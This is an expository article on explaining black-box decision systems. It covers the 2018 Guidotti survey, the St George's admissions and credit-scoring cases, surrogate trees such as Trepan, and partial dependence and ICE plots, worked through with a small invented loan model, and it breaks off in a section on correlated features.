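# Fairness, auditability and transparency in AI decision-support systems, and the methods for explaining black-box models

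## Black-box decision systems and what is asked of them

A decision-support system is software whose output, such as a score, label or recommendation, informs or makes a decision about a case. The case is usually a person, such as a loan applicant, a patient, a defendant awaiting a bail hearing or a university applicant. Some of these systems are short formulas that a clerk could work through by hand. Others are statistical models with so many internal parts that even their builders cannot follow how they reach a result, and many of these models are trade secrets. A system that people cannot follow, for either reason, is called a black box.

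*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) dates work on explaining black-box models to the early 1990s at least. By 2018 there were enough methods to need sorting, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) set out to classify them. People also want the systems to be fair, owners to disclose how they work, outsiders to be able to check them, and somebody to answer for the results. These demands are easy to confuse, and a system can meet one while failing another.

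### How a classifier turns past cases into decisions

Most of the systems discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes the features of a case, such as income or age, and returns a label from a fixed set, such as "will repay" or "will default". In the notation of Guidotti and colleagues, a learning procedure takes n past cases, each with m features and a known outcome, and produces a function b that predicts the outcome b(x) for a new person with features x. Developers keep some past cases out of training as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of test cases for which b(x) matches the actual outcome.

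A model's quality depends on the table of cases used to train it. If the recorded outcomes are earlier human decisions, the model will repeat those decisions, including their prejudices. Since the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, a model that relies on a quirk found in both will score higher on the test, and the fault will go undetected.

Many classifiers first compute a score, and a person then has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a yes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) frames this choice by its consequences, using a function V(κ(x;τ), y) that assigns a value to each decision κ, made at threshold τ, given the true outcome y. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit on a loan that is repaid and loses 4 on one that goes bad. If the probability of repayment is p, lending pays on average when p − 4(1 −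 p) > 0, or p > 0.8. A lender with the same gain that loses only 1 unit on a bad loan should accept anyone above 0.5, so the two lenders could run the same model on the same applicants and refuse different people.

### A loan model small enough to write out

Take an invented lender whose model has three features, each either 1 or 0: I for a high income, D for low debt, and A for more than two years at the current address. The formula is

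Score = 20 + 30I + 20D + 10A + 20ID

and approval needs 65 points. The last term, the product of I and D, adds its 20 points only when an applicant has both a high income and low debt. Three yes-or-no features allow eight profiles.

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Over two years at address (A) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | Refuse |
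| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | Approve |

One applicant has a high income and has lived at the same address for a long time, but does not have low debt (I = 1, D = 0, A = 1). The score is 20 + 30 + 10 = 60, and the lender refuses the application.

Only the two profiles with both high income and low debt get the loan, so a clerk who applied that rule instead of the formula would make exactly the same decisions. The address is worth ten points in every row but never changes a decision, because none of the increases it causes (20 to 30, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, 90 to 100) crosses 65. The address therefore mattered to this applicant's score but not to the decision. If the lender lowered the threshold to 60, the applicant would get the loan because of the address, since the same person with A = 0 scores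 50.

Low debt adds 40 points for someone with a high income and 20 for someone without one, so its effect can't be reduced to a single number.

### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes black-box functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. The loan formula can be a black box only in the proprietary sense, and only to people outside the lender. Even then, an applicant who could submit all eight profiles would recover the whole table. This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because 30 yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion profiles.

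American credit scores are the standard real-world example of a secret scoring system. *Credit Reporting* (Lux, Mistry and Zoltak, 2025) describes how they are calculated from a weighted formula of factors such as outstanding debt, payment history and recent credit inquiries, but critics still fault them as complex and opaque. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale (2014) reported in *The Scored Society* that credit bureaus routinely denied requests for details and that reverse-engineering the scores would be expensive and unreliable. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is also proprietary.

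Disclosing a model removes the secrecy around it but does little to make a complex model understandable. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees. It had 1,000 trees, and they called it impossible to interpret without a tool like the one they were proposing. Publishing every tree would hardly help readers understand the model.

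### Three early cases

Guidotti and colleagues motivated their survey with several failures. Three are worth examining in detail, partly because the survey's summaries differ from the original sources.

The oldest case is from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the initial screening of applications. (The survey calls these people job applicants, but they were applying to study medicine.) Franglen studied how the admissions staff chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, it matched their gradings 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database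 reproduces, estimated that up to 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Both are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. The editorial also stressed that the program reflected the staff's existing bias and added no new bias.

A senior lecturer exposed the program by chance. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open office door in November 1986 and seeing questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen of an administrator, William Evans. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant on screen as a white man. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. With the same applicant entered as a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Because both fields had changed at once, the test did not show how much each contributed.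 According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, found that a non-European name could add 15 points and that being a woman added three on average. Together these equal the 18-point gap that Collier saw.

The second case is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice, though the survey presents the flaw as an accidental artefact of the training data. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might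 be using. After the researchers showed the same pictures again with the parts that had driven each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. There was no comparison group, and being asked twice may have made the students look harder, so this is modest evidence that such pictures help trained people spot a glaring fault.

In a more natural example from the same paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist was right on 94.0 percent of test posts but only 57.3 percent of pages from religion websites. The posts contained clues, such as header lines and authors' names, that were no help in classifying other pages. A version trained on data without many of those clues did worse on the test posts (88.6 percent) but better on the websites (69.0 percent), so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the model that generalized less well.

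The third case is a disagreement between credit bureaus. *Millions of Americans Jeopardized by Inaccurate Credit Scores* (Consumer Federation of America, 2002) found that 29 percent of about 500,000 consumers had scores at least 50 points apart across Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and it attributes the gaps to differences in the bureaus' files. When researchers compared 51 consumers' records across the bureaus, 78 percent were missing a revolving account in good standing, and 43 percent had conflicting reports of how often the person had paid 30 days late. The study's sponsors admitted that this sample was small. But Citron and Pasquale mention in a footnote that 70 percent of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted VantageScore, a newer scoring system common to all three, which also suggests that differences in the data caused most of it. Guidotti and colleagues instead conclude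 from the 29 percent figure that the three scoring systems must have different undisclosed biases or else be highly arbitrary, and Citron and Pasquale also read it as a sign of arbitrariness.

In the loan model, an applicant with I = 1, D = 1 and A = 1 scores 100. If one bureau's file wrongly records high debt, the same formula gives 60 and the lender refuses the loan. Studying the formula would not reveal the error, because the error is in the bureau's file. The Federation calculated that a borrower wrongly pushed below the usual cutoff of 620 would pay $124,067 more in interest over a 30-year mortgage of $150,000.

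### Five demands

In its guidance *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the American standards institute NIST lists "accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, and says developers have to balance them.

Explainability concerns people's understanding of a model and its decisions. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand either one, and an explanation is an account that should be both true to the model and understandable to a given person. The credit study shows that a true explanation can still fail to inform the person who receives it. Nearly 70 percent of the 1,704 credit reports that the Consumer Federation of America examined gave as the main factors "serious delinquency, derogatory public record, or collection filed", or some mix of these. Consumers did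 not learn which credit account was responsible, and often could not tell which of the three factors applied. This also damaged contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision with some prospect of changing it, because it is hard to dispute an entry that nobody will identify.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* notes that the word can mean either that one can see through a thing or that the thing is free from secrets. Disclosure can explain very little. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, publishes the relative weight of broad categories such as credit utilization, the share of a credit limit in use, but Citron and Pasquale point out that outsiders do not know whether using 25 percent of a limit is better or worse than using 15 percent. The score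 itself can also mislead. After studying 200,000 files from each credit bureau, the regulator CFPB warned in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study finds credit scores used by consumers* (2012) that lenders may use a very different score from the one a consumer buys.

Fairness concerns how a system treats different people and groups, and an open system can still be unfair. If the invented lender printed its formula on every application form and added a line deducting 15 points for a foreign surname, the system would be completely open but unfair. St George's came close to this, because although the school hid its program from applicants, the program's rules were readable. According to IEEE Spectrum, the readable rules gave the commission concrete evidence of discrimination that was common, and harder to prove, at other British universities.

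A system is auditable if it leaves enough evidence and allows enough access for an outsider to check claims about it. A secret credit score might treat every group fairly, but no applicant or regulator could confirm it. Citron and Pasquale wanted to see the source code and the programmers' notes before ruling out bias in credit scoring. The amount of access needed depends on the question, however, and Collier needed just a few minutes with a running program and read none of its code.

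Accountability means that identifiable people must answer for a system and put right what it does. St George's failed to ensure this for years. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. Lowry and Macpherson report the commission's view that all staff involved in selection are responsible for finding out what a program contains, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted them, according to Hansard's *St George's medical school* (1988). The commission chose not to serve the formal notice the law allowed. The school had wronged perhaps 240 people, if the estimate of 60 a year held for the program's four years. It tried to trace them and offered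 places to three.

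## The 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues and its four problems

Guidotti and colleagues, six computer scientists in Pisa, built their survey around differences in what people want explained. A regulator may want to know how a lender decides in general, while a refused applicant may only want to know why it refused their application. Each earlier method had relied on its own definition of an explanation, often unstated, so the researchers defined the problems first and then classified the methods by problem. The survey circulated as a preprint before *ACM Computing Surveys* published a revised version in August 2018, and the two differ in several places.

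Both versions describe an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is both accurate and comprehensible. Not every system needs an explanation, and Guidotti and colleagues would accept any black box for spotting cats if the result has no consequences.

### The four problems

As before, b is the black box and x is one case, while X is a set of cases. The letter c stands for an interpretable predictor, one whose workings a person can follow. The letter f is whatever process a method uses, and ε is the step that turns its result into something to show people. The subscripts g and l mean global and local.

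Model explanation asks for an account of the whole black box. A method has to build an interpretable predictor from b and X, and then derive an explanation E from it:

c_g = f(b, X), then E = ε_g(c_g, X)

For the invented lender, b is the scoring formula with its 65-point threshold, X is the eight profiles, and c_g could be the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low". This rule matches the formula on all eight profiles, so its fidelity is 100 percent. The preprint's definition requires that c_g be able to mimic b, and the journal version leaves that condition to the surrounding text, but neither version sets a minimum fidelity. The formal definition therefore allows even a rule that refuses everybody, which matches the formula on only six of the eight profiles.

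Outcome explanation asks only about one case:

c_l = f(b, x), then e = ε_l(c_l, x)

The refused applicant has a high income, a long stay at one address and debt that is not low. Changing one feature at a time gives a score of 100 with low debt, 50 with a shorter stay and 30 without the high income. Only the change in debt leads to approval. The local rule "refuse if debt is not low" matches the decisions for this applicant and all three variations, and it explains the refusal well. But it is wrong as a description of the whole model, because the lender also refuses people who have low debt but no high income.

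Inspection asks for a picture or a text, r, that displays some property of the black box:

r = f(b, X)

The model inspection problem doesn't require a predictor that stands in for the black box b. One common solution is the partial dependence plot, which charts the model's average output at each value of a feature. Half of the low-debt profiles get the loan and none of the others do, while a quarter of profiles get it whichever address they have. The plot would show that debt matters and the address doesn't, but not that low debt helps only people with high incomes.

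Transparent box design starts without a black box. The task is to use a training set D of past cases and their outcomes to learn a predictor c that people can follow. The lender would train a rule learner on its old loans and use the resulting rule directly. That rule might differ from the formula because it depends on whether past borrowers repaid. If people with low debt and ordinary incomes usually did, the rule might well approve them. The lender would judge the rule by its accuracy, since fidelity has no meaning without a black box to imitate.

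The boundaries between these problems are unclear. Guidotti and colleagues place inspection "somehow in the middle" between explaining a model and explaining an outcome, and they list three methods under two problems each. Saliency masks, which highlight the parts of an image or text that most affected the outcome, make up 12 of the 22 methods listed under outcome explanation in the journal version. They fit its definition awkwardly, because it requires a local predictor and a highlighted patch of a photograph does not predict anything.

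### How the survey sorts the methods

The survey sorts explanation methods by four criteria. The first is the problem a method addresses. The second is the type of explanation, with eight main types: decision trees, decision rules, feature importance scores, saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes (typical example cases) and activation maximization, which looks for the inputs that most strongly activate a given part of a neural network. The third is the type of black box. Some methods explain only neural networks, only tree ensembles such as random forests, or only support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes using a few critical training cases. A method that works on any model is called agnostic. The fourth is the type of data: tables, images or text.

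In practice these criteria overlap heavily. Of the 25 methods for model explanation in the journal version, 24 work only on tables. Half of the methods for outcome explanation work on images, and all of those explain neural networks. A hospital that wanted a whole-model explanation of a system for reading X-rays would have found one candidate in the list, PALM, which accepts any kind of data.

Methods also differ in the access they need to the black box. Some need only to submit inputs and record the outputs. Guidotti and colleagues call these generalizable, because a procedure that ignores a model's internals should work on any model, including types it wasn't designed for. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is one of these methods and fits a decision tree to a neural network's outputs. Other methods use the model's internals. For example, the method by Fung and colleagues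 converts a linear support vector machine into rules and can't be used on very different models.

If the invented lender answers only yes or no, queries will recover its rule but not the ten points for the address. Someone who reads the formula will see those points and may wrongly conclude that the address affects decisions.

Querying a model is riskier when the inputs are images or text. Many methods create queries by changing an input at random, and a deep neural network's output can switch after a change too small for a person to notice. The results may therefore reflect the network's behavior on strange inputs more than its ordinary decisions. Guidotti and colleagues observe that methods for images and text should in theory avoid completely random changes, and that not all do.

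### Desirable properties, time and expertise

The main properties Guidotti and colleagues want in an interpretable model are interpretability, accuracy and fidelity. They add fairness, defined as protecting groups against direct or indirect discrimination, and privacy, which means that the model does not reveal sensitive information about people. They also want monotonicity, so that raising an input consistently moves the result in one direction. The loan formula has this property, since a higher income, lower debt or a longer stay never lowers the score.

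The list includes usability because people tend to trust models that help them with a task, and an explanation they can question is more usable than a fixed text. The other items are reliability under small changes, scalability to large data, generality across datasets and "causality". Here, "causality" means only that controlled changes to the input affect the model's behavior, so a feature could meet this requirement without influencing whether people repay their loans.

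Interpretability also depends on the reader. Besides global and local scope, the survey names two dimensions that reflect this, the time available and the reader's expertise. A simple explanation is better when a disaster is imminent, while a loan officer can study a longer one. Specialists may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model. The journal version mentions that ε_g could tailor an explanation to people with different backgrounds, but the formal definitions contain no term for the user. They require an explanation from a "human-interpretable domain", so the same explanation would qualify for an actuary and for a first-time borrower.

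Guidotti and colleagues found very little discussion of complexity in the literature. Some researchers use a model's size as a proxy for it, measured by the depth of a tree, the number of conditions in a rule or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. By these measures the lender's rule has two conditions and its formula has four weights, but conditions and weights are different units. Guidotti and colleagues concede that when two representations describe the same model, judging which is more complex can be very subjective.

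### What the counts measure

The preprint ends with a summary of the references under each problem. The journal version lists the methods in four tables, and its totals are quite different from the preprint's.

| Problem | References in the preprint's summary | Methods listed in the journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 23 | 25 |
| Outcome explanation | 7 | 22 |
| Inspection | 13 | 20 |
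| Transparent box design | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 77 |

The journal total contains 74 different methods, because three appear twice. The preprint's count of 23 methods is also inaccurate, because it includes an older survey of rule extraction and a paper that compares existing techniques. It also omits one method that appears in Guidotti and colleagues' detailed list, which has 22 entries for model explanation.

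Outcome explanation rose from 13 percent of the references to 29 percent of the listed methods within months. Little of the increase came from new research. Of the 15 entries added under that heading, only two date from 2018, and the oldest is from 2006. Guidotti and colleagues had searched more widely and had also reclassified some methods. A method that uses game theory to explain single predictions moved from transparent design to outcome explanation, and one that reconstructs images from a network's internal signals moved from transparent design to inspection. The counts therefore fairly record what the six authors found and how they sorted it, but they are a poor measure of where researchers were putting their effort.

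### How later surveys re-sorted the field

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues published an influential survey in 2020 that made explanation one part of "responsible AI", alongside fairness and accountability. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) summarize its definitions in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. Interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model that makes sense to a human observer, while explainability is active and covers whatever a model does to clarify its workings. In the 2018 survey, interpretability had meant the ability to explain. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also created a separate taxonomy of explanation methods for deep learning.

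Bodria and colleagues, who include Guidotti and two more of the original six authors, reorganized the 2018 scheme by the type of explanation the user receives and the type of data. For tables, the explanation can be feature importance scores, rules, prototypes or counterfactuals (similar cases that the model decides differently). For images, the options include concept attribution, which measures how much a human concept such as stripes affects the answer "zebra". This arrangement is easier to use because someone who has a table of loan data and wants rules can look up the methods directly.

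In 2018 the Pisa group wrote that Trepan and a similar method, DecText, could potentially open any black box, but the 2021 survey, by close colleagues, marks both as specific to one type of model. A method may be designed for neural networks but not use their internal structure, so its label depends on whether a surveyor classifies it by its stated purpose or by its procedure.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merged the terms and categories of more than 50 surveys. They found that even the most detailed earlier collections each had aspects that the others lacked. They also distinguish terms more finely than the 2018 survey, which treated interpretability and comprehensibility as synonyms. They call a model transparent if a person can understand how it works, and interpretable if the person can also understand what it is for.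 Comprehensibility also requires interaction, so that the person can explore the model step by step or correct it.

More recent reviews focus more on the people who use explanations. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, compares several of them. One examines which people need which explanations at each stage of a system's life, another covers designing and testing explanations with users, and a third examines whether understanding a language model helps anyone improve it. The four sorting criteria in the 2018 survey did not include any of these questions.

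The surveys also differ in which methods they cover. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, collected 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 algorithms. About 82 percent of the algorithms appear in fewer than five of the surveys, and only about 9 percent appear in ten or more, so someone who read only one survey would miss most of what the others cover. They searched for methods that can explain any type of existing black box, and they required surveys to have at least ten citations unless they were very recent, so the figures describe the better-known surveys. The number of surveys that include a method indicates how well surveyors know it, not how good it is.

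### Many definitions of an explanation

According to Guidotti and colleagues, one of the most important open problems was that researchers did not agree on what an explanation is. Some offered a set of rules, others a decision tree or a prototype. In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that the field had "completely ignored" the need for a common formalism and for a list of properties that an explanation should guarantee, such as soundness and completeness. In the journal version, they wrote more mildly that the matter had not yet received enough attention.

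It has received attention since then. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) proposes a unified mathematical framework, arguing that missing definitions lead to ill-posed questions and cluttered taxonomies. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls for rigorous definitions, rigorous computation and certified results, and bases its case on the record of formal methods. There has also been some skepticism. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of open challenges, repeats a warning that a detailed problem formulation can become irrelevant when the method of interpretation changes.

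Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make the most pointed criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They argue that researchers usually start with an algorithm and never define what a correct answer would be. Their example is LIME, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues tried on the husky classifier. Nobody defined which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as correct.

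Suppose, for example, that a model has to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y, but the model must use it to cancel the noise in X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. More realistically, suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct the reading.

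Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods mark suppressors as important, including LIME, counterfactuals and Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. They want any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the thing being predicted. Models that people regard as understandable without any extra tool can also fail this condition, since the best linear model in the example gives X₂ the same weight as X₁.

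Whether it is a mistake to credit X₂ depends on the question. If someone edits X₂ on a form and leaves X₁ alone, the output changes, so a programmer checking the formula has good reason to call X₂ important. But if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction and the output stays the same. A doctor who took the credit for age as evidence of a risk factor would be misled. The condition is therefore persuasive for scientific discovery and choosing treatments, but less so for someone who only wants to know what the formula computes.

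In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues distinguished explaining a finding in the data from explaining how the black box works, and said that the two need different analyses. In their example, taken from an earlier paper by Haufe, a surgeon needs to know where in the brain a function originates, whereas a device that lets paralyzed patients communicate only has to pick up the right signals. But the formal definitions do not record which purpose an explanation serves, so a method can satisfy them and still give the wrong kind of explanation.

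Researchers are no closer to agreeing on what an explanation is than they were in 2018. Sovrano and colleagues count at least five definitions in the literature, each from a different strand of philosophy, and choose the one that treats explanations as answers to questions. Zhong finds three camps on how "interpretable" and "explainable" are related. Some researchers hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, others that an explainable model is interpretable but not always the reverse, and many use the words interchangeably. In 2018 few people had tried to define an explanation formally, and now there are several competing definitions. A single definition may not even be desirable. Haufe and colleagues expect standards of correctness to differ between uses. They ask that each method have a stated problem and be tested against data where the right answer is known,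 which researchers can do without agreeing on one definition.

### Comprehensibility and hidden features

Guidotti and colleagues' second complaint was that nobody had seriously tried to measure how comprehensible an explanation is. In the preprint, they wrote that nobody had run real experiments on how long people need to understand one, but they had found a few by the journal version.

Researchers have since produced many measures, but most of them test something else. Bodria and colleagues describe one for stability, which compares the explanation e of a case x with the explanations of similar cases x′:

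L = the largest value of ‖e − e′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The numerator of L is the distance between two explanations, and the denominator is the distance between the two cases they explain. A large L means that nearly identical applicants get very different explanations. According to the paper, higher is better, but with this formula lower is better. For faithfulness, a tester removes the features identified as important in an explanation, one after another, and checks whether the model's performance falls accordingly. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. An unreadable explanation could do well on both tests.

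Bodria and colleagues also describe evaluations in which experts do their real work or laypeople do simplified tasks. These measure understanding, but only for one task and one audience at a time. Sovrano and colleagues, comparing methods in 2026, found no general numerical measures of faithfulness, robustness or complexity that apply to every method, and relied on their own reading of the literature. Under complexity they list the number of features and the size of rules, much the same counts that some researchers used in 2018. Researchers can now better measure how an explanation relates to the model, but measuring how it relates to the reader is still an open problem.

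The remaining gap is features that the examiner can't see. Nearly all the methods in the survey assume a complete list of the black box's inputs, but a lender might link an application to other data. Suppose the invented lender buys a list from a data broker and deducts 40 points from everyone on it. If two applicants both have high incomes, low debt and long stays at their addresses, but only one is on the list, they would score 100 and 60, and the examiner would see identical forms with opposite decisions.

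The problem would be worse if the broker's list contained mainly people who had moved recently. The address would then predict refusals, and an explanation method would give it as the reason. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the evidence assigned to a hidden feature could in principle be reassigned to the visible features from which it can be inferred, but here that would produce the same wrong reason. An applicant who believed it might stay at the same address for two years, apply again and be refused again because the name was still on the list. Better queries don't solve this, because an examiner can't deliberately vary an undisclosed input. The examiner needs the full list of inputs, which only the lender or someone with power over the lender can supply.

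## Explaining a whole model with a simpler one

An examiner who knows all of a model's inputs and can query it freely can try to imitate it with a simpler model, called a surrogate. The examiner trains the surrogate on the black box's outputs instead of the actual outcome of each case. *ReasonX* (2026) shows how to do this in five lines of code, which train a neural network, collect its predictions for the training cases, and fit a decision tree to those predictions. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds a label. In this example, the tree can have at most three questions on any branch.

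### How Trepan grows a tree

An ordinary decision-tree learner splits its training cases at every question, so it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree using only a few cases. A tree learned from a trained network avoids this limit, because the network can label any number of new cases. Craven and Shavlik used this idea to build Trepan, described in their 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

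Trepan first replaces the true label of each training case with the network's answer. It then adds one question at a time, always at the leaf where a better answer could raise fidelity most. The priority of a leaf n is

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases for which the leaf's label matches the network's. To choose the next question, Trepan invents cases that fit every answer on the path down to that leaf, gets the network's label for each, and looks for the question that best separates the labels. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, per question. It stopped dividing a leaf once it was 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the cases there got the same label, and it stopped altogether at 15 questions.

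Suppose the black box is the invented lender and all eight profiles are equally common. A tree with the single question "low debt?" approves the four low-debt profiles and refuses the rest, matching the lender on 6 of 8 profiles (75 percent). The high-debt leaf has priority 0.5 × 0 = 0, because the lender refuses everyone there. The low-debt leaf has priority 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Trepan would split that leaf next. Adding the question "high income?" separates the low-debt profiles the lender approves from those it refuses, and the two-question tree matches the lender on all eight profiles.

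Trepan can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold. For example, a single test of whether both income is high and debt is low reproduces the lender's decisions. Such tests make a tree shorter, but each one takes longer to read.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, but with the labels of the black box b in place of the true outcomes y. For a surrogate c and a set of test cases,

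accuracy(c) = share of cases where c(x) = y

fidelity(c) = share of cases where c(x) = b(x)

If a black box is right 60 percent of the time, a perfect copy of it has 100 percent fidelity and 60 percent accuracy. A rule that is right 95 percent of the time on the same yes-or-no task can agree with the black box on at most 65 percent of cases. The rule would be much better for making decisions but would be a poor explanation of the black box.

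Craven and Shavlik measured both on four tasks, and compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
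| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The Trepan trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer questions, averaging 10 for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. But Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test the trees on readers. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

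On promoters, the tree classified the DNA correctly more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two possible labels, the table's figures also show how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeated. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of cases, and the tree made the same mistake on about 3.8 percent, so it repeated about 40 percent of the network's errors. For heart disease, it repeated about 90 percent. Someone who studied the promoter tree to find the network's faults would have missed most of them, even though the tree had a fidelity of 85.7 percent, meaning it agreed with the network on that share of cases.

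### What an average hides

The one-question tree disagrees with the lender only about applicants with low debt but without a high income, whom the tree approves and the lender refuses. If they made up 5 percent of applicants, the tree's fidelity would be 95 percent, even though it would fail to match the lender's decision for any of them. A rule that refuses everybody would also have 95 percent fidelity if the lender refused 95 percent of applicants, so an examiner should check fidelity separately for approvals and refusals.

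The pattern also appears in real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that a tree imitated a simple statistical model of people's incomes with 96.1 percent overall fidelity on a ranking-based measure, but that its rate of agreement with the model differed by 4.5 percentage points between groups. Across the study's datasets and models, the groups with the worst fidelity were generally minorities.

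A preference for short explanations can make this worse. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the designer's goal as a trade-off, which for a tree could be

minimize (share of disagreements) + λ × (number of questions)

where λ is the price of one more question. For the lender, refusing everybody costs 0.25, the one-question tree costs 0.25 + λ, and the two-question tree costs 2λ. If λ is above 0.125, the best "explanation" is the rule that refuses everybody. The paper advises reporting the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

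A stricter standard requires c(x) = b(x) for every possible input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a computer can check this quickly for two decision trees by comparing their leaves, but the difficulty depends heavily on the types of model. For most black boxes, examiners can only check agreement on a sample.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

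To compute a partial dependence plot, the inspection method that Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, set one feature to a value v for everyone in the data, leave their other features alone, and average the model's outputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ b(v, rᵢ)

Here N is the number of people, rᵢ stands for person i's other features, and b is now the model's score instead of its yes or no. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate line for each person before averaging. These lines are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves:

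ICEᵢ(v) = b(v, rᵢ)

The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves. For debt in the loan model, there are four different curves.

| Applicant | Score without low debt | Score with low debt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high income, short stay | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| No high income, long stay | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| High income, short stay | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| High income, long stay | 60 | 100 | +40 |
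| Average (partial dependence) | 40 | 70 | +30 |

Low debt adds 30 points on average, but it adds 20 points for applicants without a high income and 40 for those with one. The average also depends on who is in the data. If 80 percent of applicants didn't have a high income, the same formula would give an average effect of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 points.

Opposite effects can cancel out completely in a partial dependence plot. Goldstein and colleagues modeled a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The plot for treatment was flat, which suggested that the choice made no difference. But the curves for individual patients showed predicted effects ranging from 3 points better to 3 points worse on a standard depression scale, a clinically important difference. The model generally predicted that married patients would do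 better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

Crossing curves could also come from noise. To check, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial datasets in which the effect of treatment did not depend on the patient, fitted the same kind of model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 others. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable, which would happen by chance one time in 20. This is moderate evidence that the pattern was in the data, though the researchers were judging their own plot.

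### Correlated features and impossible cases

Suppose the lender adds two features, age and years in work. To plot partial dependence at 30 years in work, we give everyone that value, including the 20-year-olds, and average the model's scores. Nothing in the training data constrained the scores for these impossible applicants, so their part of the average may be arbitrary.

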